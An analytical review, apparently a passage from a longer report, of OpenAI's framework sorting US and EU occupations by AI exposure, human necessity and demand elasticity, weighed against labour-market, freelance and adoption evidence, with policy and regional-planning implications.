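In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, Richmond's former employer, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report projects the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present and compares it with the actual number of jobs. The economy has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with 33.4 million on the old trend, according to Irwin and Brown's Axios article *1m+ missing jobs* (2026).

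About 700,000 of the 1.5 million shortfall (about 4.5%) is an actual fall in white-collar employment since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The remainder is an estimate of how much white-collar employment would otherwise have grown, which nobody can observe, so the shortfall is not a count of people who lost their jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

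They also found signs of weaker demand for beginners. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings that were entry-level in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the economy as a whole, the share was almost unchanged. An 8% drop would, for example, reduce a 20% share to 18.4%. The change is modest, but it fits the ADP finding that young workers bear most of the adjustment.

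The report does not test the four groups, because its white-collar category includes fewer than half as many jobs as OpenAI's three exposed groups. It also cannot isolate the effect of AI. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

### How much of this AI has caused

An analysis from Brookings, a think tank in Washington, argues that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups of workers are premature. It reviews the first version of the ADP study alongside studies with different findings. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, for example, used the Current Population Survey and found that unemployment rose less among workers in more exposed occupations, as it did in Richmond's table. Iscenko and Millet found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022,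 before ChatGPT came out. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better.

Brookings also warns against relying on what companies say about their layoffs. A chief executive who hired too many people during the pandemic has an incentive to blame AI, because that sounds better than admitting a mistake. The mix of occupations has changed at about the same pace since ChatGPT's release as it did after computers and the internet became commercial products, which is another reason to doubt these claims.

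The August 2026 revision of the ADP study addresses part of this criticism. The gap for young workers remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms or computer occupations. By November 2022, the relative position of exposed occupations had returned to about its pre-pandemic level, so the later fall was more than a correction of a temporary boom.

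The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. If employers wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, employment would fall most in exposed occupations because they employ many graduates. But AI would cause the same pattern if it were especially good at what people learn in formal education. Accounting for education would reduce the estimated gap in both cases, so the reduction wouldn't show which explanation is right.

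Brookings is therefore right that nobody has established how much AI has contributed. There is stronger evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed jobs, since payroll records, Census research on graduates and job postings all suggest this. None of this work shows that the problem is worse in OpenAI's high-risk group than in the other exposed groups.

### Testing the growth group

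The growth group is the easiest part of the framework to prove wrong, because the framework predicts that employment in these occupations could rise even as AI does more of the work. Software developers and graphic designers are good test cases because Richmond lists them among the occupations with the most elastic demand.

For software developers, the evidence so far is mixed. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) uses the ADP data to compare employment by age from 2021 to 2026. Since ChatGPT's release, the number of young developers has fallen notably, while the number of older ones has stayed about the same or grown. The growth among older developers fits OpenAI's prediction, but the decline among young ones doesn't.

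Customer service representatives show a similar pattern by age to software developers, even though OpenAI puts them at high risk. If demand for software were already making a large difference, young developers should be doing clearly better than young customer service representatives. A full comparison would need total hours worked in each occupation, because growth among older workers could outweigh the decline among younger ones.

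Freelance work may react sooner than ordinary employment, since a client who no longer needs help can stop posting projects. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers, published a study of how AI is changing freelance work. They found that demand is shifting between kinds of services, clients are combining tasks in new ways, and AI-related projects have larger budgets.

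Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), which uses data up to April 2026, reports that AI-related projects had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same type of work and month. Clients offered hourly rates only 1.5% higher, but the freelancers they hired worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Together, the higher rates and longer hours give a 43% increase (1.015 × 1.41 = 1.43), close to the difference in budgets. The figures come from different sets of contracts, but they suggest that the larger budgets mostly pay for more work rather than higher hourly rates.

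This is encouraging for freelancers who get such projects, but it isn't evidence that AI has increased the total amount of work. Clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to ask for AI, and would have had larger budgets anyway. To test the growth prediction, OpenAI and Upwork would need to check whether total hours rose in a category such as graphic design, including projects that don't mention AI.

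Other counts of Upwork projects point to a shrinking market. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports figures from the data company Vollna, which analysed more than 2.2 million projects from 2025. New projects fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing and 27% in IT and networking. In the first half of 2026, projects fell by 19.1% overall and entry-level projects by 29.3%.

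Larger projects could make up for a 19.1% fall in the number of projects, but the average project would have to involve about 24% more hours. If AI-related projects involve 41% more hours than others and nothing else changes, they would have to reach about 58% of all projects, even if there were none before. This calculation is rough because the 41% covers only hourly contracts, but it shows why bigger budgets on some projects don't establish that total hours stayed the same.

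One category looks more like what OpenAI expects. Huxiu reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while the average value of a contract fell by 13%. Total spending therefore grew by about 65%. These figures don't prove that demand is very elastic, because a contract can be worth less if it covers less work, and a new category can grow quickly by replacing older ones. If a client orders AI-generated images instead of a conventional design, the category grows but designers as a group gain nothing.

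Upwork's annual skills report is more positive. According to *AI is reshaping work but not replacing it*, a summary for human-resources executives, full-stack software development (work on the visible and hidden parts of a website) and graphic design remained among the most sought-after skills in 2026. This doesn't necessarily contradict Vollna's figures, because a skill can remain near the top while the whole market shrinks.

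A study from the University of California, Los Angeles, follows individual freelancers rather than project postings. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that the study, by Siddiq and Zhang, covers 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Details such as education, work history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers.

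If clients increasingly choose by price, they may well buy more when work gets cheaper, as OpenAI expects. So far, any such response has been too small to raise demand across the exposed categories. But the 7% is an average, so software or design could still have grown, and companies may be moving some work from freelancers to their own staff. The freelance evidence therefore weakens the case for the growth group but doesn't refute it.

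### What would confirm or refute the grouping

Richmond's estimates of demand cover two to three years, so a fair test of the April 2026 grouping would run until about April 2028 or 2029. The first quarter of 2026 is a natural starting point because her unemployment table ends there. Researchers should keep every occupation in its original group, because moving any later to match the results would make the framework look more accurate than it was.

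The most useful comparison is between occupations that have similar exposure but are in different groups, because a ranking by exposure alone could not predict a difference between them. The table lists results that would support or weaken the grouping, after researchers account for the business cycle.

| Occupation group | Supports the grouping | Weakens the grouping |
|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | Employment falls compared with equally exposed jobs in the growth group | Employment keeps up with those jobs |
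| Will reorganize | Output per worker rises, people keep the key tasks and employment holds steady or falls | Employers remove people from the key tasks, or new demand raises employment |
| Grow with AI | Prices fall or services improve, and total hours rise | Customers buy more, but total hours fall |
| Less immediate change | Employment follows its usual path | AI causes a large fall or rise in employment |

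The expected differences may be small. On Richmond's chart, a 10% productivity gain changes employment by no more than about 4% in either direction. If high-risk jobs shrank by 2% and growth jobs expanded by 2% over several years, the difference would be four percentage points. An interest-rate rise or a change in government spending could easily outweigh that in a single occupation, so researchers would need to average over many occupations. Larger productivity gains would produce clearer results, but they could also turn some of the predicted growth into decline.

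It may take longer to find out whether human necessity matters. At a 10% productivity gain, a high-risk occupation and one that will reorganize could lose the same share of jobs, since neither has enough new demand to offset the gain. The difference should become clear once AI can do nearly all the exposed work, because employers could then do without data-entry clerks but would still need lawyers. If that takes more than three years, similar declines in the two groups by 2029 would not show that the distinction is wrong.

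Differences in hiring could appear before total employment changes much. If the framework is right about demand, employers should start hiring more young developers and designers than young workers in equally exposed high-risk jobs. If hiring remains equally weak in both groups through 2027, the case for treating them differently will be harder to make.

OpenAI could improve the test now without collecting new data. Richmond had to count the employed people in each group to calculate unemployment rates. Publishing those totals for every quarter since 2021, with margins of error and separate figures for workers under 26, would show whether employment in the groups had begun to diverge.

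## Applying the method to the European Union

In June 2026, Richmond applied the framework to the EU's 27 countries. She kept the US exposure scores, re-estimated human necessity and demand, and combined the results with European employment figures. The resulting shares are similar to the US ones, partly because she chose the exposure cut-off to match the US results.

### Translating American occupations into European ones

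ESCO, the EU's list of occupations, is more detailed than O*NET. For example, it has a separate entry for literature teachers in secondary schools. An official table, called a crosswalk, connects 940 O*NET occupations to 2,609 ESCO occupations through 4,210 links. Richmond weights each link by how closely the two occupations match.

| Type of match | Number of links | Share of links | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
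| Exact | 498 | 12% | 1.00 |
| Narrow | 227 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Close | 1,432 | 34% | 0.80 |
| Broad | 2,053 | 49% | 0.70 |

Nearly half of the links are only broad matches, in which one occupation is a more general category than the other. When an ESCO occupation has several links, Richmond uses the weights to combine their exposure scores, apparently as a weighted average. But at least half of the ESCO occupations have only one link, so the weight has no effect on their average, and an occupation whose only link is a broad match gets the full American score.

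Richmond had no exposure score for 136 ESCO occupations, about 5% of the total, and left them without a group. She used the ESCO descriptions to make new estimates of human necessity, elasticity and the net employment effect, with European institutions and buyers in mind. Each occupation still has one set of estimates for the whole EU, although licensing rules differ between countries.

She also set the exposure cut-off at 50% instead of 15 hours a week. She writes that 50% best preserves the US split between less and more exposed occupations, that European data on task times are less complete, and that 15 hours is a larger share of a shorter working week. Shorter weeks explain only part of the change, since 15 hours is still only 43% of a 35-hour week. The rest may come from a difference in measures, if the US chart uses a narrower measure than the total theoretical exposure used for the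 European cut-off.

The last step is to count workers. Richmond uses Eurostat's 2025 employment figures for people aged 15 to 74, which are divided into broad groups of the international classification ISCO-08. She splits each group among ESCO occupations in proportion to US employment in 2024. If a group contains two occupations whose US counterparts employ 300,000 and 100,000 people, the method assigns three quarters of the group's workers to the first occupation in every EU country, whatever the real split.

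### Following one occupation through the method

An employment agent matches job seekers with vacancies. Richmond describes demand for this work as inelastic, finds no strict need for a person to do it, and expects greater automation pressure. She does not publish the underlying numbers, so those below are invented.

1. **Exposure.** Suppose the occupation has an exact match with an O*NET occupation that is 80% exposed and a broad match with one that is 50% exposed. The weighted average is (1.00 × 80 + 0.70 × 50) ÷ 1.70 = 68%, which is above the cut-off.
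2. **Net employment effect.** If agents become 10% more productive at 68% of their work, each placement takes about 6% less labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, no other costs and the whole saving passed on to customers, employment falls by about 3%.
3. **Human necessity.** The model finds no physical, regulatory or relational need for a person, and the decline is too large for the EU edition's exception. The occupation therefore goes into the high-risk group.
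4. **Number of workers.** Suppose US employment figures imply that agents make up 2% of their broad group. A country with 500,000 workers in that group then has an estimated 10,000 employment agents.

The third step is open to dispute. Richmond notes that employment agents negotiate, advise on compliance and make decisions that can affect pay and workplace rights. Someone arguably has to answer for those decisions, as with a customs officer's. If the model had found a strong need for accountability, employment agents would be in the group that will reorganize.

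### Why people remain in European jobs

Richmond classes 49% of all 2,609 ESCO occupations as needing a person mainly for physical reasons, 28% for regulatory or accountability reasons and 9% for relational ones. Under the framework, none of these reasons applies to the remaining 14%, about 365 occupations.

These are shares of job titles, so a rare specialty counts as much as nursing. The large physical share may partly reflect how finely ESCO divides manual work. The percentages in Richmond's chart are weighted by employment, according to its caption, so readers should check which kind of share they are quoting.

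The share of titles with no identified need for a person and the share of employment in the high-risk group are both 14%, but this is a coincidence. Some occupations with no such need, including travel agents, are expected to grow, and others may have too little exposure to be at high risk.

Some of the European judgements seem to fit only part of an occupation. For example, Richmond puts linguists in the regulatory category because someone has to be accountable for multilingual legal interpretation. That is a good reason to keep a person checking a law's wording in several languages, but it applies much less to linguists who do no legal work.

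### Results across the EU

The table compares the EU and US results with those of four countries that differ widely. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many of the jobs outside the group with less immediate change are in the high-risk group.

| | Less immediate change | Will reorganize | Grow with AI | High automation risk | High-risk share of exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
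| United States | 46% | 24% | 12% | 18% | 33% |
| EU | 47% | 27% | 12% | 14% | 26% |
| Germany | 44% | 27% | 12% | 17% | 30% |
| Luxembourg | 25% | 41% | 22% | 13% | 17% |
| Romania | 59% | 20% | 11% | 10% | 24% |
| Sweden | 41% | 33% | 16% | 10% | 17% |

Sweden and Romania have the same high-risk share for different reasons. In Romania, most jobs have too little exposure to reach the later tests. Sweden has many more exposed jobs, but most of them are in occupations that will reorganize or grow. Luxembourg has the most exposed workforce in the EU, yet its high-risk share is slightly below average.

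These differences come entirely from the share of workers in each broad occupational group. Richmond applies the same labels and the same US proportions within each group to every country. Two countries with the same mix of broad groups would therefore get identical results, even if one required a licence for a job and the other let anyone do it. The figures can't show whether Germany is less prepared for AI than Sweden, or whether its laws protect workers better. Richmond also warns against reading them as a ranking of readiness.

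She argues that licensing, public budgets and workplace rules determine much of how AI affects employment, and she had the model factor them into its assessments of occupations. But the country results do not reflect national differences in any of these institutions.

### What the Finnish check shows

Richmond tested the use of American proportions against data from Finland, which publishes employment counts for much narrower occupational groups. She kept the Finnish totals for the broad groups but replaced the American split within them with the actual Finnish split for 2023. No group's share changed by more than 0.85 percentage points.

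This is reassuring about the Finnish totals, but the counts for individual occupations could still be wrong. If the method counted 10,000 too many people in one high-risk occupation and 10,000 too few in another, the high-risk share would stay the same. Even the narrower Finnish groups contain several ESCO occupations, so Richmond still had to use American data to divide them.

The check covers only one country, and the American proportions may fit others less well. It also assumes that every occupation's label is correct, so it does not test whether the exposure scores, necessity judgements or elasticities are right for Europe. Even an error of 0.85 points would matter when comparing countries, because many of their high-risk shares are within a point of each other.

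### Why Europe's high-risk share is smaller

The high-risk share is four percentage points lower in the EU than in the United States, and the reorganizing share is three points higher. Richmond attributes these differences to the mix of occupations. Europe has relatively more jobs in manufacturing, skilled trades, transport, care, education and public services, while the United States has relatively more in management, sales and business services that companies can deliver online.

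Part of this explanation fits the results. Teachers and public officials may do work that is exposed to AI but still be needed, which would enlarge the reorganizing group. But more factory and trade jobs should also enlarge the group with less immediate change, and that share is only one percentage point higher. Richmond suggests that American business services could attract more customers as costs fall, yet the growth share is 12% in both the US and the EU.

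A change in the rules could also explain the pattern. In April, Richmond classified ambiguous cases with a weak need for a person as high risk, but an exception in the EU edition moves those with a decline of up to 0.5% to the reorganizing group. The exception appears beside a chart in the main text but not in the appendix on classification.

The exception can only lower the high-risk share, and it raises the reorganizing share by the same amount. The two editions differ in roughly this way. Richmond does not report how many jobs the exception moved, so it could explain most of the difference or very little of it.

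The exception may cover only a narrow range of elasticities. If labour is the only cost and customers get the whole saving, a job with 90% exposure qualifies when its elasticity is between about 0.94 and 1. For a job with 50% exposure, the range is about 0.89 to 1. The number of workers affected depends on how many elasticity estimates fall within these ranges. Customer service representatives evidently don't qualify, since Richmond describes demand for their work as "unit elastic" but still expects greater automation pressure.

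The new estimates of necessity and demand could also have changed some labels, either because European institutions differ or because a model responded differently to a different description. Richmond chose the 50% cut-off to reproduce the American split, so the similar size of the less exposed group is weaker evidence about Europe than it appears.

She already has the data to separate these explanations, because she first spread US employment across the ESCO occupations in order to divide the European groups. Adding up those US jobs using the European labels and rules would show the US result under the European method. If about 18% of US jobs were still at high risk, the mix of occupations would explain the gap. If the share fell to about 14%, the changes in method would explain it.

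The EU's high-risk group is a smaller share of workers than the American one, but it includes slightly more people. The EU has roughly 200 million workers, so 14% is about 28 million, compared with 26.6 million in the United States. A separate exposure study, *Mapping AI's Labor Impact*, also estimates that more people work in highly exposed occupations in Europe (about 42 million) than in the United States (about 34 million).

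### Other estimates of exposed jobs

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, estimates that 34% of employment in high-income countries has some exposure to generative AI (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and jobs*). In OpenAI's European results, 53% of employment passes the exposure test. The ILO figure is not limited to Europe and uses a different scale, but the gap suggests that OpenAI's definition of exposure is broad.

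The ILO's category with the highest automation potential covers 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's. Both shares are below OpenAI's 14%, even though the ILO does not remove jobs that need a person or could grow. Richmond gives no results by sex, but the two high-risk categories share many clerical occupations, so women may well be overrepresented in OpenAI's too.

In the eTrade for all interview *Generative AI at work*, Gmyrek says clerical tasks have proved harder to automate in practice than in theory. The same may be true of the clerical jobs in OpenAI's high-risk group.

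Jobs that are less exposed to AI now may become more exposed. *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), from the European Commission's research centre, tracks AI exposure in 127 groups of European occupations from 2008 to 2024. It finds that exposure grew rapidly for all categories of workers and was higher in skilled jobs than in elementary ones. The centre measures exposure partly by how much AI research addresses each mental ability, so growing exposure does not necessarily mean that employers can automate the work.

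### How quickly Europeans are adopting AI

Richmond compared the US groups with data on AI use but did not do the same for the European groups. Usage data that OpenAI released in October for nearly 100 countries could now support a rough comparison. Surveys show that AI adoption differs widely across Europe and does not correspond to the high-risk shares.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in early 2026. They found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of the Europeans. The gap in time spent using AI was wider. Americans used it during 5.2% of all working hours, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

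AI adoption by companies also varies across the EU. In early 2025, 26% of German firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI, according to the EU survey data that Bick and colleagues use. The figure was 34% in Luxembourg, over 35% in Sweden and under 10% in Romania. Germany has a larger high-risk share than Sweden but lower adoption, so pressure on its exposed jobs could build more slowly. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, finds a similar divide among the general population. In *Who uses generative AI?*, it puts use in 2025 at 17.8% in Romania, 48.4% in Denmark and 32.7% across the EU.

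Differences in occupations, industries, company size and workers' backgrounds account for 55% of the adoption gap with the United States, on average. When Bick and colleagues also included whether employers encourage staff to use AI, they accounted for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries. This is a correlation, and employers may encourage AI most where it is already useful. The result still suggests that management affects how soon exposed work changes, and the framework does not measure management.

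Workers can also start using generative AI before their employers officially adopt it. Gmyrek reports that 9.4% of Polish workers surveyed in late 2024 said their employer had officially introduced it, while 16.7% had used it in the previous week.

### Hiring and employment in Europe

European evidence does not yet show a general loss of jobs. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lebastard and Sondermann, 2026), a post on the European Central Bank's blog, compares about 5,000 firms in the euro area. It finds no significant difference in hiring and firing between firms that used AI and firms that didn't. Firms that used AI heavily were about 4% more likely to take on staff, after allowing for size, sector, profitability and outlook.

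Firms that used AI for research and innovation tended to hire, while those that used it to cut labour costs hired less and laid off more. Only 15% of the firms using AI gave labour costs as a reason. These results fit the framework's basic idea that the same technology can raise or lower employment, but they don't test its four groups of occupations, because a firm can hire engineers while cutting clerical jobs.

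Firms that use AI heavily may also have been growing for reasons the survey does not capture. A later analysis of the same survey found that 70% of euro-area firms used AI in late 2025 but only 7% used it intensively, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. Expectations are gloomier over a longer period, with more than a quarter of German firms expecting AI to lead to job cuts within five years, according to an Ifo Institute study cited by RTÉ.

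Bick and colleagues studied industries in 29 European countries and found no clear link between AI adoption and employment growth since 2019 or 2022. But productivity grew about 2 to 5 percentage points more between 2022 and 2024 in industries where the adoption rate was ten percentage points higher. If productivity rises and employment doesn't fall, output must grow, which is what the framework predicts where demand is strong. However, Bick and colleagues do not establish that AI caused the productivity gains, and employment can fall in particular occupations even when the industry's total doesn't.

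In *Across the Atlantic*, Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) compared large firms in the United States and the EU from January 2021 to October 2025, using data built mainly from online résumés. Early-career employment fell after 2022 in both places, and the drop was larger in occupations more exposed to AI. Once the researchers removed changes that affected a whole firm, the declines were similar in the United States and the EU.

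This suggests Europe's smaller high-risk share may not mean milder effects on people in exposed jobs. The comparison has limits, because Bagnoli and colleagues studied only large firms and measured exposure from the tone of news coverage about AI and particular tasks. Their results can still be consistent with the central bank's, because Lebastard and Sondermann looked at total staff, and small firms accounted for the extra hiring they found.

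*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, a French Treasury review (Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of the age difference. Employment in French IT and information services fell by 3.0% between late 2023 and late 2025. Job losses among workers aged 15 to 29 would have reduced it by 3.8% on their own, but employment in other age groups rose slightly. The French statistics office did not establish that AI was the cause, and a weak economy usually hits young workers first.

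*How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues, 2026) found that job advertisements increased in occupations exposed to AI, while the required skills became narrower and more technical. This increase may not lead to more jobs for beginners, who may lack those technical skills.

Eurofound also tracks company announcements. Its chart *Announced net employment effects of restructuring mentioning AI* (2026) counts every job gained or lost in a case that mentions AI, even if AI was only one of several causes. The chart can show whether such announcements are becoming more common, but not how many jobs AI has eliminated. It also misses employers that stop hiring without announcing it.

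### Responses from officials and unions

The French Treasury review is an early official use of OpenAI's framework in Europe. Chopard and colleagues cite the American results among estimates of the share of exposed jobs that range from 5% to 60%, and they call such estimates speculative. They describe the 24% of jobs that will reorganize as facing a marked shift in tasks, but leave out Richmond's warning that employment in them may decline. They also reproduce her chart of elasticities without saying in the caption or reading notes that a language model produced the values, so a reader could easily mistake them for measurements of customer behavior.

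In the foreword to the EU edition, OpenAI's Chatterji called the evidence mixed and warned that limited effects could become more widespread. He was more confident on 30 June, the day after the European launch, when he told the European Central Bank's forum that jobs data contradict the fear of AI unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*.

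European unions have made their own demands about AI and work, though not in response to OpenAI. In *Europe must shape AI before it reshapes Europe's jobs*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues that companies receiving public support should have to agree their transformation plans with unions. It also wants the EU to plan for new jobs as well as manage job losses.

industriAll Europe, which represents industrial workers, calls for a right to challenge and overturn automated decisions. Such a right could change the framework's results. If job seekers could demand that a person review an automated rejection, employment agencies would need someone with the authority to do it. The work of an employment agent might then have a regulatory need for a person, which would move the occupation out of the high-risk group without any change in what AI can do.

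## Using the results for policy and planning

Richmond gives separate policy advice for each occupation group. The groups can help officials decide where to look first. They are much less useful for deciding how much to spend, because the framework does not predict how many people will lose work or when.

### What OpenAI proposes for each group

For occupations at high automation risk, Richmond recommends early-warning systems, local monitoring, reskilling and help for workers who move to roles where people remain essential. In its web summary, OpenAI singles out workers with few routes into related jobs and places where the high-risk jobs are concentrated. The sorting is a reason to monitor data entry before plumbing, but it does not show that retraining works or which new jobs are safe. Many roles where people remain essential are in the group that will reorganize, where employment may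 fall, so a clerk could spend two years training for one and finish just as employers cut back.

For jobs that will reorganize, Richmond suggests staffing standards, professional guidance and other rules that affect workload, service quality and workers' autonomy. The suggestion follows from human necessity. For example, if AI lets a public defender take on twice as many clients, a caseload limit affects how much attention each client gets. But the framework does not measure quality, so it cannot help set the limit. Such rules can also move an occupation to another group, whether or not they help anyone.

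For jobs that may grow, the proposals include more training capacity and changes to public purchasing and to how insurers pay for services. Payment rules can limit that growth. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a counselling session, but an insurer still covers only eight sessions per patient. Patients may get no more care, and clinics may need fewer hours of work. Covering more sessions would turn some of the saving into extra care and jobs. But OpenAI chose the growth group using demand estimates from a language model, so it would be safer to add training places in stages, as hiring rises.

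OpenAI also recommends policies that encourage AI adoption in these occupations. The framework supports this only if customers buy enough extra output. Otherwise, faster adoption reduces employment sooner.

Richmond recommends better measurement and continued monitoring for jobs with less immediate change. This proposal is the easiest to justify because it makes sense even if some of the labels are wrong.

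### Proposals for the European Union

In the EU edition, Richmond offers six preliminary principles. One is to expand the AI Observatory, part of the EU's Apply AI Strategy, into a live system that links data on occupations, skills, vacancies, wages, training and moves between jobs. Another is for member states to use this data in national readiness plans that connect AI adoption with training, public employment services and talks between employers and unions. The plans would also include support modelled on "flexicurity", which combines flexible hiring and firing with generous help for people between jobs.

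The other four principles are to design policies around workers' knowledge of their jobs, target support at occupations under pressure, teach every worker basic AI literacy, and run pilots to find out what works.

The case for the observatory is strong because, as OpenAI notes on its web page about Europe, major changes appear in employment totals only after firms and workers have begun to adapt. The framework is less useful for national plans because it applies the same labels in every country. A German planner, for example, would have to add information about licensing, collective agreements and AI adoption. Universal AI literacy may be worthwhile, but the case for it does not follow from a method that puts 47% of EU jobs in the group with less immediate change.

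Richmond also lists research questions for the pilots, including how much demand and employment grow when AI lowers the price of an occupation's output. Which occupations belong in the growth group depends on the answer, so a good pilot could test the framework as well as a policy. For example, a government could subsidize AI-assisted tutoring in some towns, then compare tutors' total working hours there with those in similar towns without the subsidy.

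### How people misread the groups

The 18% are the highly exposed jobs that remain after Richmond takes out those expected to reorganize or grow. The most tempting mistake is to read them as jobs that AI will eliminate. Kollmeyer came close to this in MarketWatch, which overstated the threat, but in the next sentence she understated it by writing that these jobs were more likely to be reorganized or to expand than to be lost outright. Richmond says something similar, but about highly exposed jobs in general.

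The high-risk group has 18% of jobs, about 26.6 million, but this share is not a forecast of losses. The scale on Richmond's chart of employment effects ends at a 4% decline for a 10% productivity gain. If every occupation in the group shrank by 4%, roughly 1.1 million jobs would be lost. Larger productivity gains could eliminate many more.

The "less immediate change" label applies only to the next two to three years, and Richmond warns against regarding these occupations as "permanently insulated". The framework also does not cover self-driving trucks. Low exposure to language models is therefore not enough reason for a careers adviser to recommend truck driving to a school-leaver, who may work for more than 40 years.

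People may also apply an occupation's label to one worker or employer. Suppose one customer service representative resets passwords by chat, while another arranges payment plans with worried patients at a hospital's billing desk. A bank that denied both a mortgage because of the label would treat very different risks as the same.

The label also leaves out the effort of adopting AI. OpenAI notes that employers have to redesign workflows, connect AI to existing systems, manage errors and work out whether automation is cheaper than paying staff. A company with 300 bookkeeping clerks has far more to gain from this effort than a shop with one part-time clerk.

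### A procedure for a regional planner

A regional planner can use the groups to draw up a first list of occupations to watch and then check the list against local evidence.

1. **Count local jobs by occupation.** National shares are a poor guide to a county with a large call centre.
2. **Apply the groups.** Without a full public list of labels, the planner has to start with the published examples, apply the three tests to other occupations and leave doubtful cases unassigned.
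3. **Vary the uncertain inputs.** The planner should try half credit for tasks that need extra software, a different exposure cut-off, higher and lower elasticities, and a looser definition of human necessity. The exposure levels from the Bureau of Labor Statistics provide a second check on the exposure test.
4. **Check vacancies, hiring and hours.** The planner should compare each occupation with the same occupation in similar regions and with less exposed jobs nearby. Falling vacancies are not enough to blame AI, since the decline in exposed occupations began before ChatGPT came out, as Brookings notes.
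5. **Act where the evidence agrees, and repeat the check regularly.** Occupations that change groups easily call for closer monitoring before the region commits much money.

The next table applies the first three steps to part of an imaginary county. The job counts and the results of the changes are invented, but each change is plausible given the uncertainties in the framework.

| Occupation | Local jobs | First group | Change tested | New group |
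|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 2,000 | High automation risk | All of the changes below | No change |
| Customer service representatives | 3,000 | High automation risk | Count customers' preference for a person | Will reorganize |
| Software developers | 2,000 | Grow with AI | Assume weaker demand | High automation risk |
| School teachers | 4,000 | Will reorganize | Raise the exposure cut-off | Less immediate change |
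| Lawyers | 500 | Will reorganize | Assume lower fees attract many clients | Grow with AI |

The first estimate puts 5,000 jobs at high risk. The number falls to 2,000 if only the customer service representatives move out of the high-risk group, and rises to 7,000 if only the developers move into it. The planner could start preparing help for bookkeeping clerks now, since they are in the high-risk group in every case. For the other two occupations, the planner could check local hiring before funding large programs.

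To design that help, the planner also needs to know the workers' ages, pay, savings and qualifications, and which jobs are open within commuting distance. The framework includes none of this. It also cannot show what a large local employer intends to do, which could matter more than any national estimate.

ChatGPT data do not fill this gap. Pamela Mishkin led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left the company in May 2026. She said in a Washington Post article, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), that usage data cannot show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker, but watching a company redesign its workflow to eliminate that worker can. A planner may therefore learn more from regular talks with the county's largest employers than from another exposure score.

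### Where displaced workers could go

*Workforce in motion*, from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans, or 7% of current employees, may need to change occupations over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how it affects demand for labour.

They expect automation to reduce labour demand by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs, while growth creates demand for more than 40 million. Much of the shift would take place within occupations, so many fewer than 36 million people would have to change occupation. These model results cover other forms of automation as well as AI, so they are not a forecast for OpenAI's high-risk group, which counts everyone in certain occupations, including people who may keep their jobs.

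Ramírez and colleagues also assess how hard each move would be. A direct pathway leads to a growing occupation with little retraining and no loss of income. Only about one in seven of the workers who need to move has a direct pathway, which would be about 1.6 million people. Almost half face what they call an unpaved pathway, which involves large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credentials.

More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the bottom two fifths of the wage distribution, mainly in office support, retail and sales, and transport. Much of the growth is in healthcare, construction and management. About 85% of growing jobs require some kind of credential. Employers can drop a credential they merely prefer, but lawmakers or regulators generally have to act to change a legal requirement.

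OpenAI advises helping workers move into roles where people remain essential, but licensing can make those roles hard to enter. A nursing licence helps protect nurses' jobs from automation, but it also keeps a displaced clerk from becoming a nurse without years of training. A planner would need to pay for that training and the clerk's living costs during it, or find jobs that are easier to enter. The planner should also check that employers have vacancies for newly licensed workers.

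### How fast to prepare

A region's budget depends heavily on how quickly AI spreads. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, without assigning probabilities to them. They work with the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, but write that the views are their own.

In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. Displaced workers look for new jobs, mainly in other occupations. Unemployment rises when workers lose cognitive jobs faster than the rest of the economy can hire them. The last row of the table applies the model's employment changes to the 11,500 jobs in the imaginary county, all of which are cognitive.

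| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks affected by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | About 120% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Jobs lost in the imaginary county | About 60 | About 450 | About 2,470 |

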